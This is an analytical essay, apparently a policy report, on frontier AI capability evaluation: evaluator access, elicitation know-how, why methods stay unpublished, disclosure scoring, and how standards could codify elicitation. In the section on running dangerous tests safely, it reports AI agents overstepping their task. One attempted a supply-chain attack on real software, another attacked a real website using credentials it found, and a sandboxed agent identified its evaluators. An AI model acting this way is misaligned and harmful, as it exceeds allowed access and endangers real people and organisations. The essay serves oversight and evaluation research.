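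On 12 October AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the reversal would last, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

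The announcement didn't make fully clear what AISI had regained. According to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, and Narayan didn't list all the models under test. The one he named came from Google, whereas the reported White House request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement doesn't show that AISI has since seen Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has confirmed that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

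Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the interval between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. The count leaves out the earlier weeks without Mythos 5.1. Seventeen days is longer than a complete round of light testing on AISI's 2024 schedule. If a developer offered two weeks of access before a launch, a delay this long would use up all of it.

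A law could make access less dependent on goodwill. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the model, including its source code. But this power is for investigations and doesn't give the AI Office a standing right to test each model in the weeks before release. The Office would also need people who know how to evaluate the model, and any outside experts it appoints would come from the same small field. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should give third-party evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't settle what that means in practice. These evaluators usually work with limited access, little technical information and short deadlines.

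### How know-how goes out of date

Losing access also makes testers worse at their work, because they have to relearn some of their skills on each new model. AISI's experience with cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) shows how quickly a team's expectations can go wrong.

In April 2026 AISI tested a preview version of Claude Mythos on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. It then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no route planted for an attacker to find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

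AISI's staff had planned to use the test for several months. TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* says GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of tokens. De Zoete admitted the institute had expected this series of tests to last much longer. The model's cyber safeguards were off, and the NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

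A team that had lost access after working with GPT-5.6 Sol would have had good reason to expect Zero Energy to challenge models for some time, and would have been wrong by the next generation. Its members would still know how to build a scaffold and read a transcript, but they would have lost their sense of how well a new model should do. That sense alerted OpenAI's researchers to the harness problem on the puzzle games. Seventeen days without access probably did little damage to it, but a year would have done a lot.

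Teams without special access can also practise on open-weight models. Developers publish these models' weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A university team could use such models to practise almost all evaluation skills, including training away refusals.

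The delay matters because models change a lot in half a year. Open-weight models also give no practice with the private settings and tools that a company uses for its own closed models. AISI measured the lag for cyber ability, and it may differ for biology or long autonomous tasks. Even so, open-weight models limit how far developers can monopolise elicitation skill, because outsiders who can't practise on the newest closed models can still practise on models about as capable as those of half a year earlier.

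### Computing power and threat information

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than the industry's data centres might suggest, because a team testing a closed model sends requests to the developer's computers and pays by the token. At about $50 a run, ten successful attacks on the Zero Energy range would cost around $500, much less than the staff time needed to build it. Runs with budgets of tens of millions of tokens can cost far more, and a committee that required them for every test would exclude some small evaluators. A funder could solve that problem by covering the cost, without anyone having to learn a new skill.

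A team needs its own large computers mainly to run the biggest open-weight models or to train a model further. It can't train a closed model further without the developer's permission, however much hardware it owns. So when a team seems to lack the computing power to evaluate a closed model, it often lacks access instead.

Governments have better information about threats than frontier laboratories do. UK AISI said in 2024 that working out how a model could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might take them. CEPA also says that government institutes have national security information that the laboratories lack. According to CEPA, the American government has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026. In Britain, the NCSC has contributed intelligence expertise to the design of AISI's cyber ranges.

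Classified threat intelligence mainly helps testers decide what to test and how worried to be about a result. It doesn't help them elicit a higher score from a model on a given task. A developer without this intelligence can still find out whether its model can break into a network, but it may not know whether a particular criminal group already has that ability or would need the model to get it. A standards committee faces the same limitation, because it can't share classified information with members from many countries and companies. But it could write general rules on elicitation and let governments supply the threat scenarios.

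Some of the specialist knowledge is scientific and has little to do with state secrets. For its tests on dangerous subjects, AISI has experts write detailed marking guides, then has a language model grade the answers and checks those grades against human experts' grades. Many people at universities could write such guides in biology or chemistry. Far fewer have experience judging what a model can do for a beginner with bad intentions, which testers also need.

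### Running dangerous tests safely

Even the leading evaluators turned out to have gaps in their own infrastructure in the summer of 2026. In August, UK AISI reported that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had gone far beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people and organisations. According to Reuters, the model was Claude Mythos 5. It tried to put malicious code into software that other people use, which is known as a supply-chain attack, but a human maintainer spotted the code and refused to approve it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

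AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a closed environment. An attacker would have the internet too. The developer's filters against cyber misuse were also off. The institute made both choices to measure the most the model could do, and it describes them as common practice in frontier evaluation.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and worked on its security with the NCSC's support. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists three changes that AISI had promised before resuming. It tightened control over internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work, but described the changes as the first phase.

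These changes have drawbacks. An agent without unrestricted internet access lacks some of an attacker's tools, so its score may understate what it could do. Real-time monitoring also takes staff or software that a small evaluator may not have. A standard would need to balance realism against safety, and in the summer of 2026 the institute perhaps best placed to judge both was still working out how to do this.

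Irregular, a private security firm that tests models for several developers, had similar trouble. Someone had accidentally connected the test environment for one of its evaluations to the internet, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website, mistaking it for part of the simulation. OpenAI says that the model also found and used login details for the site, and that Irregular has identified no effect beyond the site's own data. Irregular paused the evaluations, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* promises a paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely.

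Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and attributed them to a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator. Reuters reports that the company stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, briefly halted its internal ones, and resumed external testing at the end of August. A few organisations do much of the outside testing, so a fault at one can interrupt work for more than one developer.

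There had been earlier signs that containment was hard. In April AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

If a standards committee had been able to see everything AISI did in July 2026, it could reasonably have approved open internet access for cyber tests as the accepted practice of expert teams. AISI had tightened that practice by October, so more openness would have given the committee an accurate account of a method that was about to change.

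### How far outsiders can get

Some of the know-how is already public. AISI has shared its Inspect evaluation software since May 2024. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests, and over 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself. Apollo Research gave up its own system after trying Inspect for three months, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, which government institutes other than AISI also use.

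AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, covers the engineering around the tests in five parts: building evaluations, isolating them safely, connecting researchers to models while tracking costs, giving researchers a place to work, and running the largest open-weight models. AISI wrote it because most teams build these systems from scratch and rarely document them. A newcomer can now copy many engineering decisions that took AISI two years to reach.

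The ready-made tests in the collection are mostly open benchmarks in areas such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge. A team that runs them gains a working system and some experience, but it still has to design its own dangerous-capability tests and learn to interpret surprising results. The Playbook came out two months before AISI reported the incident with its own agents, so its section on isolation predates the security changes. AISI describes the document as a snapshot that it will keep updating.

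Public tools have made METR and Apollo less dependent on their own engineers, but both still rely on developers for models. Academic and non-profit evaluators can freely choose and publish their methods, but like everyone else, they need the developer's permission to test unreleased models.

Crowdsourcing tests whether people outside the established teams have elicitation skill. In 2025 the American non-profit Palisade Research opened AI tracks at two hacking competitions in which teams look for hidden strings of text. Anyone could enter an AI system with a scaffold of their own design. About 400 teams took part in the first competition and about 8,000 in the second, most of them human. Palisade's researchers Petrov and Volkov reported the results in *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation*.

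The best AI entries finished in the top 5% of the first competition and the top 10% of the second. Palisade paid $7,500 in prizes. The researchers used METR's time-horizon method to compare the AI systems with the human teams, and found that the systems could reliably solve challenges that took a median human participant up to about an hour. They proposed regular elicitation prizes as a cheap supplement to in-house teams.

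The experiment shows that people without official status can get strong results from publicly available models, and it cost a small fraction of what AISI spends in a year. Palisade ranked the entries against human competitors, so the results don't show whether an in-house team would have done better with the same models and tasks. An entry that beat 95% of the human teams may still have left a large elicitation gap. In November 2024, AISI launched a bounty programme to pay outsiders for new evaluations and scaffolds.

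Crowdsourcing would also be hard to extend to the tests that matter most for safety. A developer can't give thousands of strangers an unreleased model without safeguards, and nobody would run an open contest in weapons biology. Cyber security suits the method unusually well because a large community already competes on harmless practice problems. Palisade's participants may be evidence of widespread skill in cyber security but only weak evidence about biology.

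The claim that only a few organisations are skilled at eliciting models' capabilities is plausible but unproven, and Palisade's results make it doubtful for ordinary cyber tasks. No published comparison appears to have given an outside team and an established evaluator the same unreleased model, version, budget and time. The evidence that only a few organisations have access is much stronger. Developers control unreleased models and the versions without refusals, and a handful of institutes and specialists get access when the developers, and sometimes the American government, allow it.

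Sensitive threat information is also concentrated, but in governments. The ability to run the riskiest tests safely is scarce, and the summer's incidents suggest nobody had fully mastered it. Software and computing power are much easier to get. These differences matter because permission can change in days, as it did for AISI in October, while skill takes longer to develop and fades without use. If access stays narrow for years, the organisations that have it will probably become the only ones with the skill.

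## Why much of the knowledge stays unpublished

The second step of the argument is that most of the know-how of frontier evaluation is not public. This would matter less if evaluators could easily publish it, but they hold back for five reasons. Attackers could use the details. Test questions could leak into the training data of later models. Competitors could copy a company's methods. A contract may give the developer a say over what an outside evaluator publishes. And often nobody has taken the time to write the knowledge down. More staff or careful redaction would remove some of these obstacles, but removing others depends on what a company is willing to give up.

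### Details that could help an attacker

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, gives examples of details that could be dangerous to publish, including detailed information on how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon and little-known facts about specific pathogens. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much openness as possible, with a similar exception. According to UK AISI's summary, it asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and method clearly but lets them withhold weapons and cyber datasets and what they have learned about jailbreaks.

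Redaction works well for test questions. When OpenAI published a study of AI help with biological threats in 2024, it redacted the sensitive parts of example questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) recommends that other developers do the same. A reader can still see whether a question asks for a fact or a plan, and roughly how hard it is, when the pathogen's name is blacked out.

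Elicitation methods are harder to redact, because the sensitive part is often the method itself. A jailbreak that gets testers past a model's refusals would also work for an attacker, and a description without it would teach another evaluator very little. McCaslin and colleagues recommend restricted sharing here. The developer gives the details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which adds a statement about them to the public report. Readers then know that a competent outsider was satisfied, but not how to do the work themselves. More funding wouldn't remove this obstacle, though it sometimes goes away with time, since a jailbreak loses most of its value to attackers once the developer has blocked it.

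### Questions that could leak into training data

Developers train their models on vast amounts of text from the internet, so if a test's questions and answers are online, a later model may score well because it has memorized them. This problem, known as contamination, is the other reason in the Canadian guidance for withholding datasets. It may also affect what developers publish in model reports, or system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. Reed and colleagues found no example questions in the three reports they examined, and they suggest contamination may help explain why.

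For its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which it said covered biological weapons and specific steps of the route to weaponisation. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from this whether the questions call for facts or planning, or whether a good answer is a broad summary or fine technical detail. One example would have cleared up much of this, and they think publishing a single question carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set.

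A team can solve most of the remaining problem by publishing an old set of questions and paying experts to write a new one, though this is expensive because good questions take a long time to write. But contamination is weak support for the argument's second step, because it mainly gives evaluators a reason to hide questions rather than methods.

Annotated transcripts could teach newcomers to recognise spurious failures, but publishing a transcript of a solved task also reveals the solution. Evaluators could publish transcripts from tasks they no longer use, though most of those would come from older models.

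### Trade secrets

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its report on third-party assessments that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a developer's results exactly, because the techniques may depend on "company-sensitive IP" or on technical infrastructure that the company can't share securely. The Forum also advises companies to give assessors only the minimum information they need.

The Forum represents the companies whose secrets are at stake, so it isn't a neutral judge of what has to stay secret. Its claim is still plausible, because eliciting a model's best work for a safety test overlaps with ordinary product engineering. For example, the settings that OpenAI's researchers switched on for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games came from the company's own products. A scaffold that improves a model's performance in a hacking test probably also improves the coding assistant the company sells.

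Redaction would help little, because it would remove the settings that other evaluators most want to see. A research grant would not persuade a company to give up an advantage over its rivals. Waiting to publish helps more, because a scaffold tuned to last year's model is less useful to competitors, but by then it is less useful to evaluators too.

Restricted sharing can work between a developer and one evaluator, as when OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness. It works less well with a standards committee, because rival companies may have members on it who would learn any elicitation methods the developer explained. A government institute that learned the same methods in confidence couldn't pass them on to the committee either.

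### Contracts that give developers a say

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the report before publication. METR disclosed both conditions at the start of the report, in a note on its independence.

METR's earlier report on GPT-5 went through a similar review. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote in an online comment that METR had redacted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI, and details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist". He said the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought the review was reasonable for a public document that METR didn't intend as a robust form of official oversight. A committee that relied on such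 reports as evidence would therefore give them more weight than METR claims for them.

The checklist shows both the value and the limits of restricted sharing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to it made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 weren't misleading. The public learned that the checklist existed and that the answers were reassuring, but anyone who wanted to turn the checklist into a general requirement would have lacked part of its wording.

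For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got much deeper access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about how well the companies control their AI agents. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then had a right of approval over publishing non-public evidence. METR learned more than it could have from outside, in exchange for less freedom to publish what it learned.

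These cases are known because METR chose to describe its terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) had to judge evaluators' access and independence from outward signs because its researchers couldn't see the contracts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often a developer has softened or blocked a finding.

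An evaluator may also soften its findings even when its contract doesn't pressure it to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) attributes this to dependence on the developer for future work and close relationships with the developer's staff. The paper recommends a cooling-off period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer. It also recommends agreeing on access before the review begins, so that the developer can't restrict it when the findings become uncomfortable.

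In principle, this is the easiest of the five obstacles to remove, because it takes only a contract clause giving the evaluator the right to publish, with a narrow exception for security. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. Funding from someone other than the developer would also help. But as long as access is voluntary, a developer may choose another evaluator over one who insists on the right to publish.

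### Knowledge that nobody has written up

Haste best explains some omissions. McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers write model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and that many in-house teams and outside evaluators contribute under intense time pressure. The omissions also support this explanation, because a detail that one company publishes and its rival leaves out probably wasn't dangerous or commercially valuable.

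In spring 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported results on versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find the problem in a laboratory procedure. Google reported the uncertainty in its model's score but not how well human experts had done, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported the experts' scores but not the uncertainty.

Google left out expert scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for Google's six chemical and biological tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and roughly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Still, the expert scores were already public, and Google could have included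 them with very little work.

Test details also go unpublished for general benchmarks, where developers have few security reasons for silence. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a live collection of published benchmark results, shows that 78% of them lack at least one detail about how the testers set up the run. The most common omissions, each of which would fit on one line, are the limit on the model's output length and the settings that control how it picks its words.

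More time and money would remove most of this obstacle. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample entries and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the items they wanted companies to report. The exception is tacit knowledge, which an evaluator can't write up however much time the company allows.

### STREAM and the scores of three reports

STREAM provides 28 criteria for measuring how much developers disclose. Researchers from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research centre GovAI, Stanford University and other organisations wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and frontier companies. The six groups of criteria cover the threat a test is meant to help assess, how the testers built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, what human or other baseline they compared the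 model with, and how the company interpreted the result.

Under STREAM, a reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, even if somebody has published it elsewhere. STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and not red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people. Reviewers grade the reporting rather than the test, so a company could get full marks for an honest account of a badly designed evaluation.

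The criterion on elicitation is the most relevant to the know-how in dispute. To meet the minimum, a company must list the methods it used for each test, including how it prompted the model, how it sampled answers, and what tools and scaffold it provided. For full credit, it must describe in great detail how it designed the prompts, what limits it set on time or tokens, which sampling settings it chose, and what data it used for any further training. It may leave out sensitive details if a third party vouches for the rigour of the work.

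Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, which left 23 to compare. At least one report met 16 of these fully or partly for at least one test, and eight of the 16 fully. Individual tests did much worse:

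| Report | Evaluation | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

No report met the other seven criteria, which included the example question, the detailed account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. When a company missed one of the 16 criteria that others had met, the reason looks mostly like haste or habit, since a competitor had shown that disclosure was possible. The seven that nobody met are harder to explain, and the researchers could only guess at the reasons. They thought companies might withhold details of elicitation to avoid helping attackers or giving away something commercially valuable.

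These results come from three reports in a single season. The three researchers who scored them had also helped write STREAM. They acknowledge that others might score some items differently, although they invited the companies to dispute the scores before publication. Their overall impression was that reports had become more detailed. The finding on elicitation is probably the most informative, because companies had never agreed what to publish about it and elicitation depends on skill more than any other part of an evaluation.

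### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

Model reports describe tests that a company has already run. In its safety framework, a company sets out in advance how it will look for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published such frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and regulators have begun to rely on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025).

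The researchers at SaferAI took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0%, if its framework didn't mention the matter, to 100%, and calculated weighted averages. They also worked out a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
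|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing risk decisions | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Scores on the testing criteria were more mixed than the averages. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining why its elicitation methods were thorough enough, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, but five companies scored zero. On letting third parties replicate evaluations, Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25%, and both kept the right to decide whether to allow it. All twelve companies scored zero for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. METR's contract terms fit this pattern, since no company had publicly promised anything better.

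Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so the low scores don't measure how much the companies know. A company with excellent private practice but a short public document would score badly, and a company could score well while breaking its promises. They also judged frontier developers by practices that other industries had decades to develop. SaferAI had contributed to G42's framework, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had scored.

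OpenAI's results in the two studies show that a company can describe its approach without publishing a usable method. Its framework scored 90% for describing elicitation strategies in general, but its o3 report, like the other two, failed STREAM's criterion on the elicitation behind particular tests. The framework covers the kinds of technique the company considers. Meeting the criterion would require the report to include the prompts, limits and settings that produced a given score.

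The law may discourage companies from being more specific. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it. Stelling and colleagues recognise that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and consider this part of the purpose. A cautious company lawyer might still prefer a vague commitment because it is harder to breach.

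### One evaluation in a 2026 system card

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant includes an evaluation called Production Benchmarks, which checks whether the model produces content that OpenAI's policies forbid. It tests the model's safeguards rather than a dangerous ability, so its method is less useful to an attacker. An outside reader could learn a fair amount about how to repeat it from OpenAI's description, but would still need several other things.

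| Aspect | What a reader can reconstruct | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Conversations that represent challenging examples from real use | The conversations themselves |
| Selection | Cases where OpenAI's existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses | Those models' responses, and a rule for what counts as ideal |
| Scoring | Whether the output broke the relevant OpenAI policy | The verdicts on borderline answers |
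| Interpretation | Error rates are higher than in average use, because the cases are deliberately hard | How often the same failures occur in average use |

The reader also learns that the test exists because models had come close to the top score on OpenAI's earlier tests, which could no longer show much progress. The description is good enough to prevent some mistakes, such as reading the error rate as the chance that an ordinary user will get a harmful answer. A careful reader can also notice that the main measure is limited, because a model that refused every request would never produce forbidden content and so would score perfectly.

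An outsider could build a similar test from this description but not the same one, because OpenAI chose the cases based on its earlier models' failures, and only OpenAI has those records. OpenAI's August 2026 update for GPT-5.6 describes the test in almost the same words, which doesn't show whether the company had rebuilt the set around newer models' failures in the meantime. If it had, a worse score might only mean that the questions were harder.

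Restricted sharing would let one trusted evaluator answer most of these questions. Redaction would help less, because users' conversations may need heavy editing before anyone else can read them, and that editing could remove what made a case difficult.

### Published results and published methods

Evaluators already publish a great deal. Developers issue long system cards, METR and the government institutes publish reports on particular models, and UK AISI has released its evaluation software, its elicitation checklist and an engineering handbook. An outsider can learn far more about frontier evaluation in 2026 than in 2023.

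The institutes and METR have published general methods in some detail, but developers mostly publish results. A result gives a model's score without the method that would let others reproduce it or work out why it might be wrong. The method can matter even when the result is accurate. OpenAI's o3 report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score on the virology test, 59%, and disclosed that OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from several.

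SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version, which would have hidden the improvement. OpenAI couldn't have followed the recommendation, because SecureBio hadn't published it yet, and OpenAI had stated which format it used. But a reader who saw only the two equal scores would have concluded that the new model was no better at troubleshooting virology work.

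The Frontier Model Forum says full methods are useful because outside assessors who repeat a developer's test from its documentation often find errors in the original setup, unexpected sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, or biased scoring. These assessors may need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, which the Forum admits are often difficult to get. McCaslin and colleagues warn that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication, because the model, the scaffold or the questions may be private.

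The second step of the argument is therefore strongest for the elicitation that developers do on their own newest models. It is much weaker for designing a test, grading answers and calculating uncertainty, where most of the missing detail is left out because evaluators lack time or a shared habit of reporting it.

More thorough reporting would still leave out some of the skill. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample entry for an imaginary model to show what earns full credit for elicitation. In it, six researchers spend eight weeks reading transcripts for spurious failures, trying a range of prompts and scaffolds, and consulting outside experts. The entry is far more informative than anything in the three real reports. A reader could reasonably conclude from it that the team had searched hard, but couldn't tell whether the team had recognised the failures it saw.

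## Kinds of requirement and the knowledge each one needs

A committee can require a company to describe how it elicited a model's abilities even if its members don't know how to do that work well. The third step of the argument, that a committee can codify only what its members can see or check, therefore doesn't hold for every kind of requirement.

Four kinds of requirement matter here. A process clause requires a company to have a documented procedure and follow it. A reporting clause requires it to disclose certain items. A method clause requires it to do the work in a stated way. A performance clause requires it to reach a stated result but lets it choose how.

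Suppose a committee has to turn the duty to "elicit the model's capabilities adequately" into a requirement that companies can follow and somebody can check. Each kind of clause deals differently with the difficult word, "adequately". The numbers here are only illustrations.

| Kind of clause | The elicitation duty written that way |
|---|---|
| Process | The developer shall write an elicitation procedure, name a person responsible for it, follow it in every evaluation, and record each change with the reason. |
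| Reporting | For each evaluation, the developer shall report the prompts, tools, token budget, number of attempts and any further training of the model. |
| Method | The developer shall attempt each task ten times with a command-line tool and 50 million tokens per attempt, and shall tune its setup only on development tasks. |
| Performance | The developer shall reach a score that no other competent team, given the same model, tasks and budget, exceeds by more than five percentage points. |

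### What drafters and checkers have to know

The drafters of the process clause need only a rough idea of the decisions that elicitation involves, which published guidance from METR and UK AISI already supplies. An ordinary auditor could check compliance by comparing the company's records with its procedure. But a careless developer could adopt a procedure of trying three prompts and keeping the best one, follow it exactly and file the records. The auditor would find everything in order, although the model might be capable of far more than its score suggests.

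The reporting clause is harder to draft because the drafters have to know which details can change a result. Before the summer of 2026, few committees would have thought to ask whether the harness kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. They could add "any other setting that affects the result", but then the developer decides what belongs on the list. Checking for missing items is fairly easy, as the STREAM reviewers showed. Judging whether the reported elicitation was any good takes an expert, and the clause doesn't require anyone to make that judgement. A careless developer could truthfully report one prompt, no tools and a tiny budget, and still comply. A skilled reader could at least see the carelessness in the report, but couldn't see it in a procedure kept in the company's files.

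The method clause requires the most knowledge to draft, because its drafters have to know what works now and what will still work on models that don't exist when they vote. UK AISI's experience with its 2.5-million-token cap shows how badly a committee could go wrong by fixing a cap too early. Checking compliance is almost clerical, because a configuration file shows the number of attempts and the token limit. But a careless developer could comply by using the prescribed setup on a new model that needs different tools, and never read the failed transcripts because the clause doesn't mention them.

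Some method clauses go out of date faster than others, though. The rule about tuning only on development tasks is as sound for next year's model as for this year's, and the drafters could take it from a machine-learning textbook. A committee could write a fair number of method clauses about statistics and test design without inside knowledge of any laboratory, but clauses about the scaffold or the token budget would need people who had recently worked on the newest models.

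The performance clause lets the drafters leave out the method. But nobody can measure an elicitation gap directly, so the clause works only if a second team tries to beat the developer's score. The checker has to find a team at least as good as the developer's, get it access to the model, and decide whether the two teams had the same budget. A careless developer passes easily if the second team is weak, and could also tune its setup to the tasks it expects the checker to use. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on AI testing warns of such tuning under the name Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

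A committee without elicitation know-how can therefore still write a performance clause, but it has to assume that the checker will have that know-how. Relying on the checker for this scarce knowledge makes a practical difference because one skilled checking body might serve a whole continent, whereas a method clause that depends on expert knowledge has to be right when the committee adopts it and for years afterwards.

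### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice was drafted under pressure to produce a usable text quickly. Its evaluation rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mostly in an appendix that applies to the full risk assessment a company carries out before it puts a model on the market. The lighter tests that companies run at other times don't have to follow the appendix.

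| Subject | Decisive words | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|
| Level of elicitation | "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" | Performance, with no measure |
| Minimum level | "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" | Performance, by comparison |
| Techniques | "such as by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools" | Method, as examples only |
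| Evaluators' qualifications | "a PhD, peer-reviewed and recognised publications, or equivalent" | Process |
| External testing | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | Process |
| Report to the regulator | "how the model was elicited" | Reporting |

The main elicitation duty reads like a performance requirement, but it sets no numerical threshold and no test for whether a company has met it. The techniques it lists are all well known, and because the list begins with "such as", a company needn't use any particular one. The requirement to match misuse actors is firmer because it gives the company a point of comparison. But to check compliance, a regulator would have to know how well a criminal group can elicit a model and how well the company did, and governments hold most of the information about criminal groups.

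Elsewhere in the same chapter, in the rules on protecting models from theft, the drafters described an attacker much more exactly. They defined a non-state threat as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who already have major infrastructure for attacks and spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Writing that definition took no secret knowledge of evaluations. An elicitation clause could likewise require a company to use at least as much skilled labour and money as the assumed attacker, and an auditor could check this from timesheets and invoices.

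The Code doesn't do this. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a team could spend four weeks looking for abilities that such a group would have several months to find. The team knows its own model and should have a version with few safeguards, so it can probably get further in a month than strangers could. Still, the appendix doesn't say how the 20 days relate to the attacker's time.

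The rules on staff are more definite. Evaluators should combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant risk. The indicative qualifications are any of three: a doctorate, publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely use; or about three years of relevant work. Any auditor can check these on a curriculum vitae, but they don't guarantee practical skill. The physicists in Collins's laser study were qualified too, and none of those who relied only on written sources got a laser to work. Of the three, having designed a respected evaluation is probably the best sign of practical skill, although someone can be good at writing tests and poor at getting a model to pass them.

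One rule on resources comes closer to codifying evaluators' practical knowledge. It requires evaluation teams to have enough engineering support to inspect results for software bugs or refusals that could artificially lower a capability estimate. METR calls these spurious failures. Evaluators had already published this important piece of knowledge when the drafters included it. However, the rule requires a budget for the search, and a company can spend that budget without finding anything.

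External evaluation adds a second team, which is what my illustrative performance clause would need.

External evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and proper information security, and they must not depend on the developer financially. The appendix doesn't require them to repeat the developer's tests or try to beat its scores. A company may also go without them if it can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A careless developer could issue the call on terms that few good evaluators would accept. A company without external evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it makes that allowance itself.

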